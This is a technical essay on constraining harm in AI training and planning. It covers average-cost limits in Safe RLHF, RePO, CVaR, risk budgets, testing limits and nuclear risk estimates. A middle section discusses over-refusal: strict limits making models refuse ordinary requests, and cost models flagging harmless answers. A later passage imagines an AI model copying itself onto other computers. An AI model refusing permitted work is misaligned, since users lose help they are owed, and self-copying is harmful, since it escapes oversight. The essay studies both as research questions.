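A model can meet the average limit and still give many unsafe answers. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, the answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and the answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe.

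The same banking and spending happens here as in the worked example with 700 and 400, but between prompts instead of rounds, and with more credit to bank. A harmless action in that example had a cost of zero, while a very safe answer here has a cost far below zero, so on paper 99 answers at −10 would cover one at 990. The negative costs refill the budget, but a harmless answer about pasta does not help the victim of someone who got instructions for a poison.

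Training can also leave the problem in place. Once the average is below the limit, λ falls, and training focuses more on making the model helpful. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training under their own rule reduced the number of unsafe answers.

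Their rule counts only the positive part of each cost, max(C, 0). In the example the costs become 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model fails. Because no term can be negative, the average can be zero only if every term is zero. A limit on each answer can therefore be written as an average, which is the form that reinforcement learning can handle. Peng and colleagues prove that their original problem, with a limit on every answer, is equivalent to

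min over policies, max over λ > 0, of −E[R] + λ × E[max(C, 0)]

where R is the reward. (The full formula has another term that keeps the model close to its starting point.) If the model has any chance of giving an unsafe answer, a large enough λ makes that policy look terrible. If it has none, the second term is zero whatever λ is.

The algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for a mix of helpfulness and a lower harm score. The weight on the harm score, λ, never falls, and rises with the average excess up to a fixed ceiling. Safe RLHF applies its penalty to every answer, so it also pushes safe answers to become safer. Those answers then offset unsafe ones in the average, and can become needlessly restrictive.

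Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains first for helpfulness and then for safety without a separate reinforcement learning step. They used Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B, with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had published. The cost model scored the answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers to a different mix of prompts.

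| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
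| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Alpaca rows are the clearest evidence of compensation. Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar average costs, −12.50 and −13.85, but 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. On Llama the averages are much further apart, so part of RePO's gain there may come from stronger pressure towards safety. SACPO's Llama model doesn't illustrate compensation, because its average cost of 4.12 exceeds the average limit.

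RePO did not meet its intended limit. GPT-4 still rated 28% of the Alpaca answers and 31% of the Llama answers as unsafe. The cost model gave better figures, but it was also used in training, so the answers were tuned to score well on it.

### Averages, tails and worst cases

Taking the positive part of the cost stops negative costs from offsetting positive ones, but it does little about severity unless the limit is exactly zero. The costs of actions A and B are never negative, so taking the positive part changes nothing, and both still average 0.01. Other measures distinguish A from B. The table applies five measures to A, B, and a model that gives answers with costs of −10 and 5 equally often.

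| Measure | Action A | Action B | Model with −10 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.01 | −2.5 |
| Average of the positive parts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| 99% quantile | 0.01 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 5 |
| Worst case | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5 |

A chance constraint requires the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold τ to be at most δ. Dragazis and Pacchiano proposed one for drug doses. Such a constraint caps a quantile of the cost, which finance calls the value at risk. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) defines the value at risk as the smallest number v for which the cost is at most v with probability β or more. If δ is 1%, β is 99%.

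A chance constraint guarantees that bad outcomes are rare but does not limit how bad they are. Action B has a 99% quantile of zero, so it looks better than A, and it would look just as good if its rare cost were 10 billion.

**Conditional value at risk.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. The standard formula is

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(c − η, 0)] / (1 − β) }

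and the best η is the value at risk. The formula uses the positive part again, but now measured from the edge of the tail. For action B the edge is 0, so the CVaR at 99% is 0 + 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, a hundred times the CVaR of A. A limit of 0.5 would allow A and forbid B.

A limit of 2 would allow both, because CVaR is an average, and B's one terrible outcome is averaged with thousands of harmless ones in the worst 1%. Averaging only the worst 0.01% raises B's figure to 100. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that CVaR approaches the worst case as the share shrinks towards zero, but estimates then rest on fewer examples. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) caps the CVaR of a run's total cost, which bounds the worst runs but still lets the agent move harm from one step to another within a run.

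*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests a tail measure on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. The method ranks the costs of the trained model's answers from lowest to highest and compares them, rank by rank, with those of a reference model. The weighted sum of the improvements must reach a set amount, and the weights determine which ranks count. With weights that correspond to CVaR, 97% of answers were safe according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before training. A version that concentrated on a single quantile, the counterpart of a chance constraint, reached only 88% and varied widely between training runs.

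The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and did worse on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%. The rest were ties, and the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

This method's sum counts only the ranks where the trained model improved, so gains at some ranks can still offset losses at others. Unless the weights exclude ordinary answers, a model could meet the requirement by improving those a lot while its worst answers got worse. The guarantee holds only if no rank included by the weights gets worse. The reported losses at these ranks typically approach zero by the end of training.

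**High-confidence guarantees.** A cap on expected cost can also fail because nobody knows the true average. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside, train the model on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then test it on the prompts they held back. From the test they calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

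average + t × s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of test prompts, and t a factor that depends on the chosen confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The chance of returning a model whose true average breaks the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses.

The guarantee covers only the average cost. If half of a model's answers are unsafe, with a cost of 5, and the other half have a cost of −10, the upper bound on its average cost is about −2.1 when it is tested on 1,000 prompts at 95% confidence, so it passes easily. Testing it on more prompts would only make it pass more reliably, and half of its answers would still be unsafe.

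Rare severe harm causes a different problem because the formula assumes that the test average roughly follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for action B. In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 trials, all the costs are zero, so the average, the standard deviation and the upper bound are zero too. B would then pass a limit of 0.005, half its true average. The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, and it would catch B, because its safety margin depends on the largest possible cost. With 1,000 trials and costs between 0 and 10,000, the margin is about 387. But action A would also fail if the tester knew only that costs could reach 10,000. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 1.5 trillion trials.

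**Budgets that must hold at every moment.** An ordinary budget lets an agent do all its harm at the start. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) requires the total cost after t rounds to be at most c × t, for every t. An agent allowed 0.1 per round must then build up unused allowance before it takes a costly action. In the earlier example, it can alternate between the free action and the costly one, starting with the free one, and earn the same 700 as under the ordinary budget. When costs are unknown and random, the paper's algorithm skips any round in which it might break the limit, and it aims to use slightly less than its allowance so that it skips less often. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the same rate as under an ordinary budget.

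So the rule prevents early bursts with little loss of reward, but late bursts remain possible. After 900 rounds with zero cost, the agent may take an action with a cost of 1, ten times the average allowance, in each of the last 100 rounds.

**Summed violations.** The positive part also works for agents that act in steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) adds up max(c − τ, 0) over all steps, so a step below the limit cannot offset one above it. An action counts as safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every situation it might lead to still offers a safe action. The paper's algorithm does not need to know a safe policy in advance. It breaks the limit while it learns, but with high probability the sum of its violations grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average violation per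 episode shrinks towards zero.

The total is still an aggregate, so one excess of 0.5 counts as much as fifty excesses of 0.01. And c is the mean cost of an action, so it doesn't show how severe a single harm can be. If the harm in action B has a cost of 1, the highest on the researchers' scale, the action's mean cost is one millionth, and the algorithm would record no violation under any practical threshold, even in the round when the harm occurred.

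**Thresholds from the remaining budget.** Tomashevskiy's controller sets each round's threshold by dividing the remaining budget by the number of rounds left. It guarantees that every action meets the current threshold, as long as a safe enough fallback action exists and the cost estimate is accurate. In four simulated driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The comparison was with the same driving policy without a controller, so it does not show whether a budget-based threshold works better than a fixed one.

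The threshold can become very loose near the end. If an agent with a budget of 100 uses none of it for 999 rounds, its threshold in the last round is the whole 100, unless traffic conditions tighten it. Many rules of this kind therefore need a separate cap on single actions.

### Can a model be trained under a strict limit?

Many researchers accept that a limit on the average lets some harm through but still prefer it, because they think a strict limit on every possible answer is impractical. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the problem with the strict limit hard to solve with neural networks. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that enforcing a strict limit leads to "brittle max-violation optimization", in which training focuses on the single worst answer.

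Pandit and colleagues also use a positive part, but they take it after averaging. Their penalty is λ × max(average cost − d, 0), where d is the limit. Peng and colleagues take the positive part of each cost first, so they penalise the average of max(cost, 0). With a limit of zero, the model with costs of −10 and 5 gets no penalty under the first formula and a penalty of 2.5λ under the second.

The usual method with an adjustable penalty weight relies on strong duality, a theorem by which the right weight leads to the same solution as the limit itself. The theorem normally needs at least one policy that stays strictly inside the limit. An average of positive parts cannot go below zero, so no such policy exists when the limit is zero. This is one reason why λ, the weight in RePO, only rises and does not settle at a fixed value. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained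 Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality* (Ma et al., 2025) proves that a related method converges without the theorem, though its experiments used a simple grid world.

The brittleness objection also applies less to RePO, because RePO sums the excesses of all unsafe answers in a batch instead of focusing on the worst one. But a batch contains only answers the model happened to generate, so this kind of training can make unsafe answers rarer without guaranteeing that none remain.

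The other common objection is that strict limits make models refuse too much. A model that refuses everything breaks no limit, and Dai and colleagues warned against over-optimising for harmlessness. Peng and colleagues' results are encouraging, since helpfulness rose slightly under RePO and fell under Safe RLHF on both models. Nothing in their algorithm pushes the model to replace a safe, useful answer with a refusal. Tail-focused training did make Qwen2.5-3B less helpful, however. And the most helpful model in Peng and colleagues' table, SACPO's Llama, gave unsafe answers nearly half the time, so some helpfulness probably does come from harmful answers that a strict limit would forbid.

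Errors in the cost model are a more serious worry. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model misclassified about 14% of answers. Under a strict limit on each answer, every false alarm pushes the model away from a harmless answer, whereas an average limit allows other answers to offset it.

Pandit and colleagues found false alarms that seem to come from single words. When a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, the answer said that it takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Safe RLHF's cost model rated that answer unsafe, scoring it 0.80. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". If refusals can count as harmful, a strict limit may leave the language model no permitted answer.

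They trace part of the problem to the training data. With k answers to a prompt there are k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so 5 answers give 5 labels and 10 comparisons. A harmless answer that loses its comparisons with even safer ones can be scored on the unsafe side of zero. Their own cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels, and it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. It also treats any information that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so it may bring back over-refusal for a different reason.

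### Where later work stands

Three years after Safe RLHF, most of its successors still limit the average cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, adjusts its penalty for harm using a moving average of the cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the cap on expected cost as the standard objective.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, avoid retraining the model. They use a small set of prompts to estimate how much weight to give cost, then have the model write several answers and pick the one with the highest reward minus weighted cost. This takes much less computation, but they state that it offers the same soft safety guarantee as Safe RLHF, which applies only to expected cost.

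Research on tail risk is also growing. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to rewards, so that training improves the worst answers instead of the typical ones. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) calibrates a machine rater with human scores to keep the average score people would give the worst answers at a target level. The method needs extra samples for each answer, but fewer when the machine's ratings agree more closely with human ones.

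*BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a 2026 method that returns to individual answers. When people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe answer is always the preferred one. Because the safety labels are yes or no, a very safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. But these labels also give an insult the same weight as working instructions for a bomb.

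## Can the probability of a catastrophe be spent like money?

A planner can add up and cap the probability of a catastrophe, even one that would leave no one to keep a running total of the harm. A risk budget is a cap on the total probability of a catastrophe, divided among actions, parts or periods. If a rule assigns a cost of 1 to a catastrophe and 0 to everything else, the expected cost of an action is its probability of causing the catastrophe. A risk budget of 1% is then an aggregate budget on expected cost, with B = 0.01.

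### How small risks add up

Suppose one action has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the next has a 20% chance. An agent survives both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28%. In general, let pₜ be the chance that action t causes a catastrophe if none has happened before. Then

P(surviving T actions) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learning agent that tries to maximise this product and can ask a mentor for help.

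If each of T actions has the same risk p of catastrophe, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − p)^T. With a risk of one in a million per action, the chance of surviving a million actions is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%.

A simpler calculation adds the risks instead of multiplying the chances of survival. For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

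Leaving out the last term can only make the right-hand side larger, so P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B). The same step works for a third event, a fourth and so on, which gives the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

In the example with 10% and 20%, the bound is 30% and the true figure is 28%. Nearly all risk budgets are based on this bound because it holds however the events are related. A planner who wants a total risk of at most 1% over a million actions can allow each action a risk of 1% / 1,000,000, or one in 100 million. If the risks are independent, the true total is 0.995%, only slightly below the 1% bound.

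Adding up separate risks wastes much more of the risk budget when the risks overlap. Suppose a boat has to pass 100 shallow points, and there is a 1% chance that its depth gauge is faulty, which would make the boat run aground. A planner who assesses each point separately finds a 1% risk at each and adds these up to 100%, but the true total is 1%.

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show how quickly each step's share of the risk shrinks when a mission's risk is divided equally. For a vehicle to complete N steps safely with probability S, the union bound requires each step to be safe with a probability of at least (N − 1)/N + S/N. For S = 99%, that is 99.9% per step over 10 steps and 99.999% over 1,000. On long missions, this allows almost no risk at each step, partly because the calculation ignores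 the dependence between steps.

### Unequal shares

Ono and Williams (2008) explain in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* why a planner should divide the total risk unequally. Their example is a racing driver who wants to finish fast with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The driver keeps a safety margin from the walls because the car never follows its planned path exactly. Narrowing that margin shortens the path a lot at a corner but hardly at all on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner. Ono and Williams call this risk allocation.

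Suppose the car's position varies around the plan in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the driver is allowed a total risk of 1% over one corner and one straight. Each metre of margin adds 2 seconds at the corner and 0.1 seconds on the straight. Splitting the risk equally requires a margin of 2.58 metres at both, which adds 5.41 seconds in total. If the driver instead allots 0.9% to the corner and 0.1% to the straight, the margins are 2.37 and 3.09 metres and add 5.04 seconds, so the car is 0.37 seconds faster under the same limit on total risk.

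Ono and Williams' algorithm starts by dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps, then plans the best path outside the resulting margins. At some steps the path touches the margin, so a narrower margin would help. At others it stays well clear and uses less than its share of the risk. The algorithm moves part of this unused risk to the steps where the path touches the margin and plans again, repeating until the path stops improving. The plan never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm may stop short of the best possible division. Their companion paper, *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proves that dividing the risk is a well-behaved (convex) problem for linear systems with bell-curve disturbances, as long as the total risk is no more than 50%.

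The researchers tested the algorithm in a simulation of an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to stay as close to the bottom as possible for 100 seconds, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. They then measured the actual collision risk of each plan with 100,000 simulated runs.

| Method | Collision risk | Average height above the seafloor | Planning time |
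|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation (even shares) | Below 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
| Risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Particle control (20 sampled runs) | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481.2 s |

The method with even shares left almost all of the 5% unused, and the vehicle travelled nearly twice as high as it needed to. Particle control, which plans with a small random sample of possible runs, exceeded the limit, and its planning took longer than the mission.

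Control engineers still use the same scheme. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) also relies on Boole's inequality, but sets the shares while the system is running. In this kind of planning, probability behaves like money because the total is fixed and the planner moves it to where it brings the largest benefit.

### A series that never ends

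Equal shares fail if the agent never stops acting, because any fixed risk above zero makes a catastrophe certain in the end, so the shares have to shrink. One way is to allow action t a fraction 1/(t × (t + 1)) of the total. These fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1, however many actions the agent takes. With a total of 1%, the first action may carry a risk of 0.5%, the hundredth about one in a million, and the millionth about one in 100 trillion.

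Even if the risk allowed in each round shrinks toward zero, a catastrophe can still be certain eventually. This happens when the risk in round t is proportional to 1/t, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims to bring the total chance of catastrophe to zero, not just the average per round. Many learning guarantees don't meet this standard. For example, the guarantee by Zuo and colleagues covers the average violation but lets the total keep growing, which would be useless if each unit of violation were a catastrophe.

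An agent with shrinking shares must eventually find actions with practically no risk, or stop acting.

### Nobody sees the spending

The card company with a million-euro fraud budget can look up its losses every evening, but an agent that survives an action cannot tell whether the risk was one in 100 million or one in 1,000. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* assumes in its model that the agent "never observes the true probability of catastrophe" and sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

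Suppose an agent with a 1% risk budget takes 100 actions that each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 10%, ten times the budget, yet about 90% of such agents will cause no catastrophe. A risk budget can only be tracked with estimates, and an operator who wants to continue has a reason to make them low.

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose giving an AI system a risk budget and dividing it among the system's datasets, hardware and models. The budget caps expected harm, of which the chance of a catastrophe is one part. They say the three risks generally can't be observed directly, so a monitoring program infers them from the system's behaviour and restricts any component that seems to exceed its share. Their guarantee that the system stays within budget depends on the program's probability estimates being calibrated, which means that events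 with an estimated chance of 1% happen about 1% of the time. People can check this against the record for common failures, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### What testing can show

After n trials without a failure, a tester can rule out a failure risk of p per trial with 95% confidence only if (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failures at that risk, is at most 5%. This takes about 3/p trials. To show that a risk is within a budget share of one in 100 million, the tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure.

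If each trial is a real action with a one in 100 million chance of causing the catastrophe, then 300 million trials have a 95% chance of causing it at least once. The test would use 300 times the 1% budget it was meant to protect. Testers therefore have to use simulations, or systems whose failure does little damage.

Even harmless tests can take too long. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. It would run about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure, and one failure is far too little data to estimate the failure rate reliably.

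Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. They used data from an experiment with six programs, whose failure rates fell by a roughly steady factor with each bug removed. To reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours, programmers would have to remove 7 to 42 bugs, depending on the program. Finding the last bug alone would take 19 to 66 years, even if the software handled only one input a minute and the tests ran 1,000 times faster than that.

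According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software but concedes that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini recall that they had also examined other kinds of evidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice, and that each ran into limits as the requirements became stricter.

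### Survivors ask for a new budget

Suppose an operator gets permission to run a 1% risk of catastrophe for one month. If the month passes safely, a request for another 1% seems fair, since last month's risk did no harm and the benefits of the next month are just as large. But if every such request is granted, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%.

Spending money leaves less to spend, but someone who survives a 1% risk is in the same position as before. A cap of 1% a month is therefore a per-event limit, with each month as the event. Keeping the five-year total at 1% means fixing the period in advance and counting every risk taken, including those that did no harm. That allows an average of about 0.017% a month.

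The operator can correctly object that past risks are irrelevant to a decision about the future, but that is a reason not to set a total at all. If each month's benefits justify a 1% risk, the operator could ask at the start for approval of a total risk of about 45% over five years, and the people exposed could judge that figure. Monthly renewals create the same total risk without anyone having to approve it.

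Another objection is that survival is evidence of a lower risk, which is true, but the evidence is often weak. Suppose the monthly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After 60 months without a catastrophe, the probability that it is 1% falls from 50% to about 36%, and the expected monthly risk falls from 0.51% to 0.36%.

Wang and Gros analyse the same problem for a vehicle that replans its route at every step. They define the remaining safety as the probability that the rest of the mission will go well from where the vehicle is now. If the first plan is 99% safe, the remaining safety is at least 99% on average among the vehicles that have survived. For an individual vehicle it can be much lower, for example when a current has pushed a boat towards rocks. Requiring 99% from every position could then leave the boat with no permitted plan, while allowing a new 1% risk after every good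 step would renew the budget.

They compare each new plan with the old one from the same position. The new plan has to be at least γ times as safe, where γ is at most 1. Keeping the old plan always satisfies this, so the vehicle never runs out of permitted plans. But the factors multiply, so if a 99% safe plan is followed by 59 revisions with γ = 0.999, the guarantee falls to 0.99 × 0.999^59, or about 93%. A planner who wants to guarantee 99% at the end has to start with a safer plan or set γ to 1.

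Risk budgets can also add up across organisations. If ten companies each allow themselves a 1% chance of causing the same kind of catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 9.6%.

### Risks with a shared cause

The union bound holds even when risks share a cause, because it bounds the chance that at least one thing goes wrong. Many safety calculations depend instead on the chance that several things go wrong together, and a shared cause can make those calculations useless.

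Butler and Finelli give the example of a system that runs three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and takes a majority vote of their outputs. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1%. Separate teams may misread the same specification in the same way, and ruling that out by testing would require measuring joint failures as rare as the system failures themselves.

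A shared cause also makes it hard to say which component's budget a risk belongs to. Suppose an AI model learns from its training data how to copy itself onto other computers, and its hardware gives it the network access to do so. The danger requires both the data and the access, so neither component has a separate risk to count against its budget. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their division into datasets, hardware and models is only an approximation, and that the rating procedure has to assign such interactions to one component or another. That may be good enough for deciding what to restrict first, but the three figures don't measure separate risks.

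### When the estimate itself is wrong

If tests can't support a figure such as one in 100 million, it has to come from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument is sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

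A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the reported one.

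One in 1,000 is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

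Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had less than a two in a billion chance per year of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected figure was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, though nobody could have known that in advance.

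Many shares of a risk budget usually depend on the same argument, so one flaw can make them all wrong. Suppose the agent with a 1% budget for a million actions relies on an argument that has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each action has a risk of one in 1,000 instead of one in 100 million, and a catastrophe within a million actions is practically certain. The total risk across both cases is about 1.1%, with 1% from the sound case and 0.1% from the flawed one. If the chance of a flaw were 1%, the total would be about 2%. But if each action depended on its own argument, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total would be about 64%.

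If a whole series relies on the same safety argument, dividing the risk budget into smaller shares cannot bring the total risk below the chance that the argument is dangerously flawed. A budget of one in a million for the series would be meaningless if the argument had a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerously wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate of one in a billion can raise it far more than lower it, because there is hardly any room below it. They also reject the conclusion that nothing can ever be safe enough. Using several independent arguments that an activity is safe reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, and they praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining three. Where an estimate also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, people can check those predictions against the record.

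### Predicted and observed core damage

For nuclear reactors, estimated accident rates can be compared with the accident record. Engineers list the ways a plant could fail, estimate how often each would happen, and add the results. One result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel is damaged badly enough to threaten public health if its radioactive material escaped. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics said the estimates were far lower than the accident record implied. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) replied for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* and reported both sets of figures.

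| Source | Core damage per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Models of 61 US reactors | One in 250,000 to one in 10,000, with a median of one in 20,000 |
| US record: one accident (Three Mile Island) in about 3,840 reactor-years | About one in 3,800 |
| Published estimates from the world record | One in 10,000 to one in 500 |

The observed US accident rate is about five times the median estimate, but it is based on a single accident, which is weak evidence that the estimate is too low. At the estimated rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 17%. Estimates from the 1990s, before many improvements to plants and models, were about twice as high, and at that rate the chance is 32%.

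The worldwide accident record is harder to reconcile with the models. One count that Siu and colleagues cite has six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, while the US median rate predicts fewer than one. Three of the six were at Fukushima, where the same tsunami disabled three reactors. Counting those as one leaves four accidents, and the chance of four or more at the median rate is less than 1%.

Siu and colleagues object that such counts treat all reactors as interchangeable, although Chernobyl had a very different design from any US plant and operators have changed their plants since each accident. This is fair, so we can't tell from the world record how wrong the US models are. But the models do have gaps. Their published uncertainty ranges usually cover doubts about the input numbers but not errors in the model itself. Engineers have also repeatedly discovered kinds of accident that earlier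 studies had neglected. They developed detailed fire models only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and a French study published in 1990 showed that a shut-down reactor can be about as dangerous as one at full power.

Estimates for individual components are more reliable. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and the observed rates generally agree with those in the models. The doubt is about combining these rates into an estimate for the whole plant, where shared causes of failure and missing scenarios matter most. Reactors are also a favourable case, because the industry survives core damage and has thousands of reactor-years of experience to check estimates against. An estimate of one in 100 million for an event that has never happened can't be checked this way.

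### The case for budgeting anyway

Refusing to set a risk budget doesn't eliminate the risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a small automated aircraft that has to avoid a storm on its way to Bedford, Massachusetts. A strong enough gust could always push it off course, so the passengers accept some risk by taking off. To set a budget, they have to state how much risk they accept, and they can set different limits for different failures. In one version of the example, they allow a 1% chance of missing their scheduled stops but only a one in a million chance of entering the storm or a no-fly zone.

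The usual alternative is to give a failure a large negative reward and let the planner weigh it against the benefits. Ono and Williams object that the penalty is often arbitrary, since nobody knows how many scientific discoveries are worth one lost underwater vehicle. Ono and colleagues add that a penalty doesn't guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. A per-event limit of one in a million has a similar weakness, because the 63% risk over a million actions is apparent only if someone calculates the total.

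Comparisons between options are also more reliable than the totals. Siu and colleagues point out that the change in core damage frequency from altering a plant is less sensitive to many uncertainties than the frequency itself, because the same model produces the figures before and after the alteration. Operators use such comparisons when they ask to keep safety equipment out of service for longer, for example during maintenance.

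A planner can therefore trust a model more to divide a risk budget than to set its size. If a model underestimates every risk by a factor of five, the racing driver will still be right to take more risk at the corner than on the straight. But a driver who has agreed to a 1% chance of a crash will face a chance of about 5%.

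## Can an agent explore when one mistake cannot be undone?

Dividing a risk budget requires an estimate of each risk, which an agent that is still exploring doesn't have. It has to learn which actions are dangerous while exposed to them. Most learning algorithms do this by trying everything, which works when the learner can make up for early mistakes but not when one mistake can end the run.

### Ruin

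Money gives the simplest case, because a gambler with nothing left has to leave the table. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that starts with a budget B and adds each round's reward, a number between −1 and 1, to its balance. Play ends for good once the balance is at or below zero. The round in which this happens is the time of ruin:

τ = the first t for which B + X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₜ ≤ 0

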